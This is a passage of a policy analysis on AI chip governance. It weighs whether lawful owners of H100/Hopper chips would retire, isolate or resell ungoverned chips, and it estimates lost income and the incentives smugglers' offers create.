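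The opposing argument is that lawful owners would retire the chips or isolate them. A hyperscaler with government contracts wouldn't want its chips to end up in a smuggled cluster, and regulators could require it to keep ungoverned chips in monitored buildings. It seems quite likely that most of the stock would be retired or isolated, but isolation is much more likely than retirement. On the earlier figures, an H100 earns about $9,800 a year after running costs. If the hyperscalers own 2.5 million Hoppers, scrapping them all would cost about $25 billion a year in lost income, and cameras and inspections would be far cheaper.

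Both arguments could easily be right about different owners. Most of the chips would stay with lawful owners for years, while a minority would be sold to buyers who valued them more. Strict rules could speed up these sales. A smuggler who offers $50,000 for an H100 is offering about five years of the chip's lawful income. If new restrictions halved that income, the same offer would be worth ten years of it, and some smaller owners might sell to a broker without asking many questions.

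A government that ordered owners to retire their ungoverned chips would also need to make sure the owners destroyed them, or buy the chips itself. Even without such an order, the risk of resale would rise as owners repaid the loans that forbid sales and finished depreciating the chips, which for many Hoppers will be around 2030.
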